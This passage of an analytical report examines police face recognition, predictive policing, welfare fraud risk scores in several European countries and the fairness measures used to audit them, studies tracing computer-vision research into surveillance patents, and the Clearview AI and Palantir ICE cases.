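Police use of phones to scan faces is spreading in Britain. By May 2026, South Wales and Gwent officers had the scans in a police app, and Merseyside Police had tried them on 125 officers' phones, according to Wilding and Dathan. West Midlands Police said it had begun searching for faces from officers' body-worn cameras "in real time". The Metropolitan Police planned a test, and West Yorkshire and Thames Valley had explored adopting the scans. The Home Office said it had no plans for a national rollout, though in February it had described a new national face-matching service that could support one.

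It is harder to say how many police forces still forecast where to patrol, because no public register lists the American departments that use such software. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a 2014 survey in which 38% of American departments said they already used predictive policing, but several have since dropped it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when SoundThinking, a gunshot-detection company with its own patrol-forecasting product, took over parts of the business.

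The US Border Patrol uses forecasts about people. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quotes a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data to choose drivers whom local police then pull over. The police don't suspect these drivers of any specific crime. The Los Angeles trial offers little reassurance about such a system, because the trial's forecasts used only the type, place and time of reported crimes. To find out who is exposed to this surveillance, researchers would need a record of every driver the units chose, including those whom police searched and let go.

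## Auditing scores that select people for fraud checks

Welfare offices also use personal data to decide whom to check, and journalists have learned much more about their methods than about Border Patrol's. A risk score ranks claimants by how likely they are to be receiving money they aren't entitled to, and officials investigate the people at the top. An auditor who has the model can usually find out whether it picks some groups more often than others, but it is much harder to find out whether those groups break the rules more often.

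### How Rotterdam built its score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked them with a machine learning model that it built with the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of the model in 2023. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain how the model worked and how they tested it in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*.

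The city started with records of roughly 13,000 people it had investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". It had 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, languages, time at the current address and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Software used these records to build 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and each route through them ends in a number. Each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones, and the software combines a person's numbers from all 500 trees into a score between 0 and 1.

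Each year the city ranked everyone by score and typically investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some people only had to send documents such as bank statements. Others got a home visit from investigators, who reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city reduced or stopped some people's benefits, or demanded large repayments, even over small errors.

Bias can enter at every stage, starting with the past investigations. Rotterdam had investigated some people at random, some after anonymous tips and some through themed checks on particular groups. Suppose that 20% of men and 20% of women break the rules, but a city picks men at random and checks women only after a tip, and half the tips are right. The city will find rule-breaking by 20% of the men and 50% of the women it checks, and a model trained on those results will score women as riskier.

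Rotterdam's records were unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% of those the city checked at random. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age affected the score nearly three times as much as any other input, so the model scored young people based on very few examples.

The choice of inputs also matters, because about 20 of them concerned language, which in the Netherlands is a close stand-in for ethnic background. The cut-off is also a problem, because a city that always investigates the top of a list will investigate about the same number of people however little fraud there is. Investigators may then find more mistakes in the files they search hardest, and since Rotterdam retrained its model every year, those findings could start a feedback loop.

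### Changing one fact at a time

Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years sending information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam was the only city to hand over a working model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of it instead, but the web file behind the charts contained the actual records, without names. The city said this should not have happened.

With the records and the model, the journalists could compare how often different groups of real people scored in the top 10%. They could also isolate the effect of a single fact about a person. To test gender, they made two copies of all the records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference between a person's two scores was due to gender.

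When the journalists changed everyone in the data from a man to a woman, a high-risk score became about 1.25 times as likely, and changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made it 2.2 times as likely. Parents were in the high-risk group 1.7 times as often as their numbers would predict, but giving everyone one child made a high-risk score only 1.09 times as likely. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

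The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. When they changed every record to describe a migrant mother, more than 26% scored as high risk, over five times as many as when they changed every record to describe a single Dutch man. Some of the altered records described very unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that the migrant mothers were scored as high risk more often.

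The city withheld the labels showing who had committed fraud, citing privacy, so the journalists couldn't tell whether the model was wrong more often about migrants or mothers. They did show that two people with otherwise identical records got different scores because of gender or language. This difference is a reasonable objection to the model whatever the fraud rates are, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination.

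The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance chart, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh. If the 50% refers to the share of checks that found something, the model raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and the number of people investigated who had done nothing wrong fell from 790 to about 685 in every 1,000. But that is still most of the people investigated, and the model concentrated the checks on particular groups.

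Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the code it had written to test whether groups were over-represented. According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit that republished WIRED's reporting, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people couldn't find out whether the model had flagged them. The city told Braun and colleagues that it had changed the inputs four times before giving up, and it accepted their overall findings.

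### The childcare scandal and Amsterdam's answer to it

By then the Netherlands had had a much larger scandal. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over them in 2021. Braun and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much of the harm the algorithm caused. Strict rules also caused much of it, since parents could lose the whole benefit over a small error.

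Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes when it began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check scored new welfare applications, and the city hoped it would send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did while finding more of the applications with real problems. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

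The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score, and cut the inputs to 15, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte and carried out a human rights assessment. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, after the model flagged an application, one employee checked that it was worth investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

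A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it called for the whole project to end. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everybody was therefore disproportionate.

The city then ran the model on a year of earlier applications and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, even though nationality was not an input. Unusually, the city had also tested its caseworkers, who instead more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

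To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 50 of 100 Western ones. Counting each of the 60 as 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.125 gives about 55 problem cases in 100. Opposite adjustments bring the Western cases to 55 as well, so the training data no longer links nationality to problems. In Amsterdam, the reweighting removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but it widened the gap between parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

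In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

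The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may have been due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. That might have settled the question, but any errors in the meantime would have affected real applicants.

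### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Amsterdam defined the model as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all the people in each group. There are other measures of fairness, and which group was worse off before the model was corrected depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
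| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three rows and better on the last. COMPAS, the reoffending score that Eric Loomis's judge saw in Wisconsin, became the most famous case in the field because of a similar disagreement between measures. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

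Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings follow from each other when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Call that base rate p. Let PPV be the share of flags that are right, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Then:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

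The equation comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, a score with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 flags 300 of the 500 people who will reoffend. Since 60% of flags are correct, the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

If the base rate is 0.3 instead, with the same PPV and FNR, the score catches 180 of 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 people who won't reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17%. The score is equally reliable for both groups, but someone who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

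In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) were equal for both groups, that difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was closer to two, largely because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. In Amsterdam, the figures in the table imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones deserved investigation.

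A gap in false positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a score was badly built, but a score with equal PPV can still do harm. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, the group with the higher false positive rate will have a larger share of its innocent members punished. The base rates may also be biased, because they come from arrests or past investigations. If caseworkers were too quick to label non-Dutch applications as suspicious, the true difference in Amsterdam was smaller than 13 points.

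If base rates differ between groups and the score makes mistakes, nobody can equalise all the measures of bias at once. But better information can shrink the gap on every measure by reducing the number of mistakes. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem by comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

### Sweden, Denmark and France

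Swedish data can answer the question that the Rotterdam data left open. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those who had claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. The agency refused to release the model, but its supervisory body released the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of those cases, and the other 1,047 were selected at random. Because the model didn't influence which cases were in the random group, they can be used to estimate how often each group of parents makes mistakes.

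The table shows the main ratios from Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. A figure above 1 in the last column means flags were right more often for the group named first.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | Wrong flags among people who made no mistake | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
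| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The last three rows show the same conflict as COMPAS. The model selected people with a foreign background far more often, but its flags were also right more often for them. It also selected women more often than men, but its flags were right less often for women. Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, so a higher base rate doesn't explain this result, which is the strongest evidence of unfairness in any of these audits. However, the data are from 2017, and if about a fifth of applications contain mistakes, a random sample of this size could miss a real difference between women and men of up to about five percentage points.

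Under the agency's own fairness test, a group passed unless its share of cases doubled, halved or moved by more than 30 percentage points, so almost every group in the 2017 data would have passed. In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, began an inspection, and the agency withdrew the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, the agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI law. The agency said it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now send it absence records, which it expects to be fairly accurate.

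The evidence from Denmark is weaker than Sweden's comparison of outcomes because it is inferred from how the system works. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) argues that the Danish welfare authority's fraud algorithms risk discriminating against migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes, partly because they check for foreign ties and unusual households. Amnesty also argues that the system probably counts as "social scoring", which EU law bans. According to Computer Weekly, the authority rejected this without explaining why.

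France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million scores a month. Fifteen organisations challenged its algorithm before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more have since joined. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that low income, unemployment and disability benefits raised a person's score. The French ombudsman told the court that the algorithm was discriminatory, and the challengers submitted an internal CNAF study from 2025 that they say acknowledged discriminatory effects.

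CNAF introduced a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the agency trained the model on 12,000 randomly chosen files, which avoids the distortion that tips and themed checks caused in Rotterdam. The agency left out gender, nationality and address, and it no longer uses any disability benefit as an input. It will also keep the model fixed for several years, so the model's selections can't feed back into it.

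Receiving the minimum income benefit still raises the score, and an income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it. This is partly because the agency chose to look for overpayments of at least €600 that last at least six months. People whose benefits depend on changing circumstances have more to report and more chances to make mistakes. This difference is real, so a random sample can't remove it. The court has to decide whether it justifies checking poorer people more often.

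### The case for scoring, and how to test it

Selecting some groups more often can disadvantage them, because an investigation is itself a burden. The Swedish agency argued that it doesn't, since a human investigator always makes the final decision. In Amsterdam, though, an investigation could delay payments that people needed, and Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, said that when investigators found nothing, the city might have "wrongly harassed people".

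Officials argue more convincingly that the alternatives are biased too. Amsterdam's own test had shown that its caseworkers were biased, and the city went back to relying on them when it dropped Smart Check. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people do. Random selection treats every group alike, though investigators may still treat people differently afterwards. It also finds less, so recovering the same amount of money means investigating more people who have done nothing wrong.

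Officials also cite the cost of fraud, but their figures need careful reading. Sweden's agency estimated that parents fraudulently claimed 800 million kronor (€69 million) a year in sick-child allowance. It counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without establishing intent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that raising the threshold to four days would cut the share of faulty applications classed as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%. In France, checks of every kind corrected €1.68 billion of payments in 2024, but a quarter of that was money the agency owed to claimants. The algorithm selected fewer than 1% of the checks, and 7% of those ended in a finding of fraud.

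A fair test would randomly assign applications to selection by a model, by caseworkers or by lottery. The same investigators would check the selected cases without knowing which method had picked them. The office would record, for each group, how many checks found nothing, how much money was overpaid or underpaid, and what the checks cost the office and the claimants. About 270 checks per method would usually be enough to detect an improvement as large as the one Rotterdam's evaluation suggests. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take about 1,100 checks in each.

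No published audit compares all three ways of selecting people, which are by model, by caseworker and at random. Sweden compared a model with random selection, and Amsterdam compared one with caseworkers. France already investigates 6,000 random files a year, so to compare all three it would mainly need to add cases picked by caseworkers, hide the selection method from investigators and publish the results by group. CNAF's ethics committee warned in November 2025 that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks.

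## Tracing computer-vision research into surveillance products

The audits of welfare scores examined systems that officials had already built. Some researchers instead start with published science and trace it into products. Most of them study computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video, because face recognition and most other camera surveillance depend on it.

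*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), the largest such study, linked more than 19,000 research papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Its lead author, Pratyusha Kalluri, had previously urged AI researchers to ask how their work shifts power. *Nature* published the study in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*.

### From papers to patents

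The papers appeared between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the most influential conference in the field. The team used an existing database to find the patents that cite them. Checks by hand showed that more than 99% of the citations in the database were correct and that it included 78% of those that exist.

Six researchers then read 100 of the papers, all from 2010 or later, and 100 patents that cite them. They sorted each document by the kind of data its technology extracts. If a document fitted several categories, they chose the most specific one and treated body parts as the most specific category.

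| Data extracted | Typical purpose | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body parts | Recognising faces, following eye movements | 35% | 27% |
| Human bodies | Counting or tracking people who are walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces | Identifying objects in homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other socially revealing data | Finding a piece of clothing from a sketch | 1% | 5% |
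| Unspecified | Analysing "images" or "objects" | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | Any use that excludes people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents, the study's best-known results. With a sample of 100 papers, the true figure for papers could be from about 83% to 95%. The sample also includes only papers cited by patents, which probably have more commercial uses than other papers.

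Whether extracting data about humans counts as enabling surveillance depends on how surveillance is defined. Kalluri and colleagues define it, at its most general, as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. Almost anything in the first four rows enables surveillance in that sense.

The team couldn't read 23,000 patents closely, so they listed words that had indicated surveillance in the documents they did read. They counted any patent containing one of these words as a surveillance patent, and any paper cited by at least one such patent as contributing to surveillance. The preprint's list of 57 terms includes "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "office", "street", "friend" and "purchase".

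By this test, 50% of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were linked to patents were linked to surveillance patents, or about 330 papers. In the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers, or about 1,840, more than five times as many. Each total covers eight years, because the conference skipped two years in the 1990s and the team left out 2018 and 2019, whose papers had not had time to lead to patents. Much of the increase comes from growth in patent-linked research of every kind. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number of papers linked to surveillance patents would still have grown to three and a half times its 1990s level.

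Trinity College Dublin, where co-author Abeba Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as the institutions that contributed most. The leading countries were the United States, China and the United Kingdom. These rankings count papers, so they favour places that publish a lot. Kalluri and colleagues also found that at 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries, most of the papers that led to patents led to surveillance patents. They concluded that this is normal across the field and not limited to a few rogue laboratories.

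### How much the word list catches

That conclusion depends on the word list. Patents are long, and many of the listed words have meanings unrelated to surveillance. A patent might mention the Patent Office, or use the phrase "on the other hand". Suppose that each of the 57 terms appeared in an unrelated sense in 2% of patents, independently of the others. About 68% of patents would then contain at least one of the terms, even if none had anything to do with surveillance. Most institutions would have a listed term in more than half of their patents, whatever they worked on.

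The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But ten is a small sample. If a word were misleading in one of every five patents, a sample of ten would include no misleading uses about 11% of the time. The preprint gives no overall error rate for the list, which the team could have estimated by reading a few hundred of the flagged patents.

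Kalluri and colleagues argue that their counts are too low, because for some patents they could search only the abstract. The database also missed about a fifth of the citations. These gaps would hide some surveillance patents, but no one knows how far that offsets the false hits.

The hand-coded results are more reliable. Even with human spaces excluded, 71% of the papers extracted data about bodies or body parts, so it is fair to say that patented computer-vision research is mostly about people. The headline of Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the press release for the *Nature* paper, goes further and says that most computer-vision research "is for spying on people". The percentages only describe what data a technology extracts, so they don't establish what anyone wants the data for.

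### People as "objects"

Close reading also showed that many papers and patents include people among the "objects" that software detects, a pattern that a word search would miss. One patent refers to "objects such as people and vehicles". A paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person", "people" and "person sitting".

Co-author Myra Cheng told 404 Media in *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* that calling people "objects" dehumanises them "quite literally" and makes it easier for researchers to ignore the consequences of their work. A more ordinary explanation for the word is that the same algorithm can find cars, dogs and pedestrians, so researchers need a term that covers all of them. The usage doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide surveillance research, but it makes that research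 harder for outsiders to find.

### Patents, pedestrians and definitions

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, but the owner may never build or sell it. A patent's citation of a paper is also weak evidence that the inventor used the paper, because patents cite earlier work partly to show how the new invention differs. The study therefore traces research to inventions that companies and universities wanted to protect, but doesn't show that any of them were deployed.

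One advantage of patents is that they often state what an invention is for. Kalluri and colleagues argue that their findings therefore don't depend on "bad actors" misusing innocent research. This is convincing for a patent in their sample that proposes automated patrols of the US border, but much less so for a paper they classified under "human spaces" because it showed a picture of an office.

Data about people also have uses that few would call surveillance. A car has to detect a human body to brake for a pedestrian, and software that measures a patient's tremor has to track a hand. Both "pedestrian" and "hand" are on the word list. Luca Soldaini, another co-author, replied to the driving example by telling 404 Media that cars collect pictures of people without their consent, and that police have asked for the footage. He is right about the footage, but the risk comes from storing it,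 and a car that deleted each frame after a second would detect pedestrians just as well.

The team looked for technologies that guaranteed people control over their own data and found none in the 200 documents. This is weak evidence, because papers rarely discuss where data will be stored. The researchers also noted purposes ranging from modelling people to "soft influence" (such as targeted advertising) and "hard control" (such as border enforcement), but gave no percentages because the documents discussed them too inconsistently. We therefore can't learn from the study how much of the research serves police, armies or border guards, which matters most for the argument about power.

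The underlying dispute is over the meaning of "surveillance". *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) contrasts a neutral definition, which covers any attention to a person, with a negative one, which covers only attention involving actual or potential harm, coercion or unequal power. Kalluri and colleagues use something close to the neutral definition in their count, but end by calling for a move away from "the violence of surveillance". Their count would include a pedestrian detector even though nothing in the count connects it to violence.

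Castro (2023) had already objected to broad definitions in *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology*, a reply to Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal. He called "surveillance technology" a term that privacy advocates invented to denigrate certain products. His complaint about breadth applies here too, but London's live cameras and the Xinjiang police app are surveillance under any reasonable definition, so the term is still useful.

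### Why another count found 5.5%

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) counted papers using a narrower definition and got a very different number in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They trained a language model to identify the research tasks named in titles and abstracts, then applied it to about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019.

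The researchers treated six tasks as surveillance: recognising faces, re-identifying a person across cameras, recognising actions, recognising emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition systems. About 14,000 papers, or 5.5%, mentioned at least one of these tasks. The share would still have been below 7% if the researchers had added general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety".

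| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | One leading conference, 1990–2020 | Papers from many sources, 2015–2019 |
| Evidence | Full text and figures of 200 documents, and words in citing patents | Titles and abstracts |
| What counts | Any data connected with people, or a citing patent with a listed word | Six tasks aimed at people |
| Result | 90% of sampled papers, and 79% of patented papers from the 2010s | 5.5% of all papers |

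Most of the gap probably comes from general-purpose research. Kalluri and colleagues would count a paper that presents a better way to detect objects and tests it on street scenes, because the scenes contain people. Acharya and colleagues would leave it out unless its title or abstract named one of the six tasks. General-purpose tasks such as object detection appeared in roughly half of computer-vision papers published in 2019.

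Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative, and one of their examples shows why. In 2019, a Chinese team reported tracking individuals very accurately across six cameras in a supermarket. The improvement came mainly from general methods for training neural networks, not from new ideas about tracking people. Counting only papers about surveillance misses research on such general methods, but counting everything useful for surveillance would also include work on better camera lenses.

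The 5.5% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much published research is openly about watching people, though it excludes vehicle tracking and classified work. The 90% figure is an estimate of how much patented research handles data that could be used to watch them. Neither figure measures how much research has contributed to actual surveillance, which could be higher or lower than 5.5%.

The two studies also rank countries differently. Kalluri and colleagues found that the United States produced more papers cited in surveillance patents than the next several countries combined. In the CSET data, China produced about 5,600 surveillance papers over the five years and the United States about 1,300, with credit for joint papers divided between countries. Kalluri and colleagues cover three decades of a conference that almost always meets in the United States, while the CSET data cover a recent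 period when Chinese output was growing fast. China was not unusually focused on surveillance, since about 6% of its computer-vision papers named one of the six tasks, compared with 4% in the United States and 7% to 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

### Following a face dataset

Investigators follow a single dataset to find out what happened to individual people's photographs, which counting thousands of papers can't show. Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik of The New York Times did this in 2019 for MegaFace, a collection of more than four million photographs of about 672,000 people.

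In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a research collection of about 100 million pictures and videos that users had posted under licences allowing reuse. Researchers at the University of Washington used faces from that collection to build the MegaFace dataset and invited others to test their software on it. Participants included Google, the Chinese companies Tencent and SenseTime, and the Russian company NtechLab. The dataset contained no names, but each photograph kept a number linking it to a Flickr account. Reporters used these numbers to find people in the dataset, some of whom had been small children when a parent posted the picture.

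NtechLab did well in an early MegaFace test and later supplied face recognition for Moscow's street cameras. This evidence is more direct than a patent citation because it connects identifiable people to a named company, and that company to a police system. It doesn't prove that the software in Moscow learned from the Flickr pictures, because a company can test its software on one collection and train it on another. The university withdrew MegaFace in 2020 but couldn't retrieve the copies that others had already downloaded.

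Garcia and Katirai found another partial trail in conference sponsorship. They checked 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found evidence of military work for 29% and of surveillance work for another 15%. About 30% of the sponsors with such ties didn't advertise them. They classified each company as a whole, so a conglomerate with one police product counts the same as a firm that makes only police products.

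One of the sponsors was AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company that later renamed itself Oosto. In 2020 it paid €2,000 in prizes for a competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour, and its staff labelled the images in the competition's new dataset. The competition drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. Garcia and Katirai report that AnyVision's main clients include the Israeli authorities, and that its systems are in use across the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

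Garcia and Katirai regard the case as confirmation that people can turn fairness research against marginalised groups. AnyVision had access to this research and a motive to use it, since software that works badly on Arab faces is less useful for watching Palestinians. The case makes the worry about repairing biased software more concrete, but Garcia and Katirai don't show that any winning method ended up in an AnyVision product, and they acknowledge that sponsorship data can't establish causes.

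### Clearview AI and the courts

Clearview AI, whose software led police to Angela Lipps, is easier to trace because one company controls almost every step between the photograph and the police. Judge David Hamilton of the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit describes the process in *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026). A customer uploads a picture of a stranger. Clearview searches the photographs it has copied from public websites and returns other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion and politics.

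Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. People who sued Clearview alleged that it also gave access to political allies, including some members of Congress. Since at least its 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview has sold only to government agencies and their contractors. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with an Illinois law on biometric data. It also requires the company to let Illinois residents opt out.

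A separate group of lawsuits is unresolved. They were brought on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in Clearview's database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, with an option to demand 17% of its revenue instead. The deal put no new limits on what Clearview does, and the people whose faces it had taken would have had a financial interest in its growth.

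In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the lower court's approval of that settlement. Each resident of Illinois would have received ten shares, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody had represented the people with one share when the split was agreed. The judges did not object in principle to paying people with a stake in Clearview, or to a settlement that placed no limits on its business. The case has gone back to the lower court, and the ruling doesn't stop Clearview from selling searches to American police.

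Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

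British data protection law applies to a company with no base in the country if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people there. The appeal depends on whether Clearview's use does, a question much like the one on which the two research counts differ. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business.

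Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports the three issues before the court as described by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people. If it doesn't, they must decide whether its work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether it escapes British law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that only governments can claim states' legal protection, and that a private company doesn't acquire it by working for them. If the regulator wins, the case returns to the first tribunal, which must still decide whether Clearview broke the law and deserved the fine.

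## Showing who gains power from a surveillance system

Tracing research into patents and products shows where a surveillance system came from, but not who gained power from it. Contracts, official inventories, search logs and court filings can show whether a system widens the gap in power between the people who run it and the people it watches. Critics often say instead that a system "embeds power", which is too vague to check.

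| Question | Where to find evidence | What would count against a claim of growing power |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it, and who profits? | Contracts and procurement notices | Companies competed for the work, and the agency could replace the winner |
| Who holds the data? | Data-sharing agreements, court filings | Each agency keeps its own records and deletes what it shouldn't have |
| Who can search it? | Access rules, search logs | A few vetted staff search for specific reasons, and someone punishes misuse |
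| Who can refuse or appeal? | Policies, appeal records | People decline without penalty and get errors corrected quickly |
| What changed after it arrived? | Comparisons with places or periods without it | Stops, arrests and lawful behaviour stayed the same |

US immigration enforcement is a good case for applying these questions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, has adopted several new systems since 2025, and lawsuits and leaks have exposed many of the details.

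### Palantir's contracts

In April 2025 ICE ordered a system called ImmigrationOS from Palantir. It added the work to an existing order for Palantir's case-management software and wanted a prototype before 25 September, according to the contract notice on HigherGov, a procurement database. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists three functions: finding and arresting people ICE prioritizes, from violent criminals to people who overstay visas; tracking people who leave the country on their own; and making deportations more efficient.

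Fortune (2026) describes a $30 million contract running through 2027. A later notice on HigherGov covers licence renewals and maintenance and calls Palantir the only company capable of the work. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)* gives that award a total value of $29,898,236. Both notices modify the same order, so the two sums may overlap.

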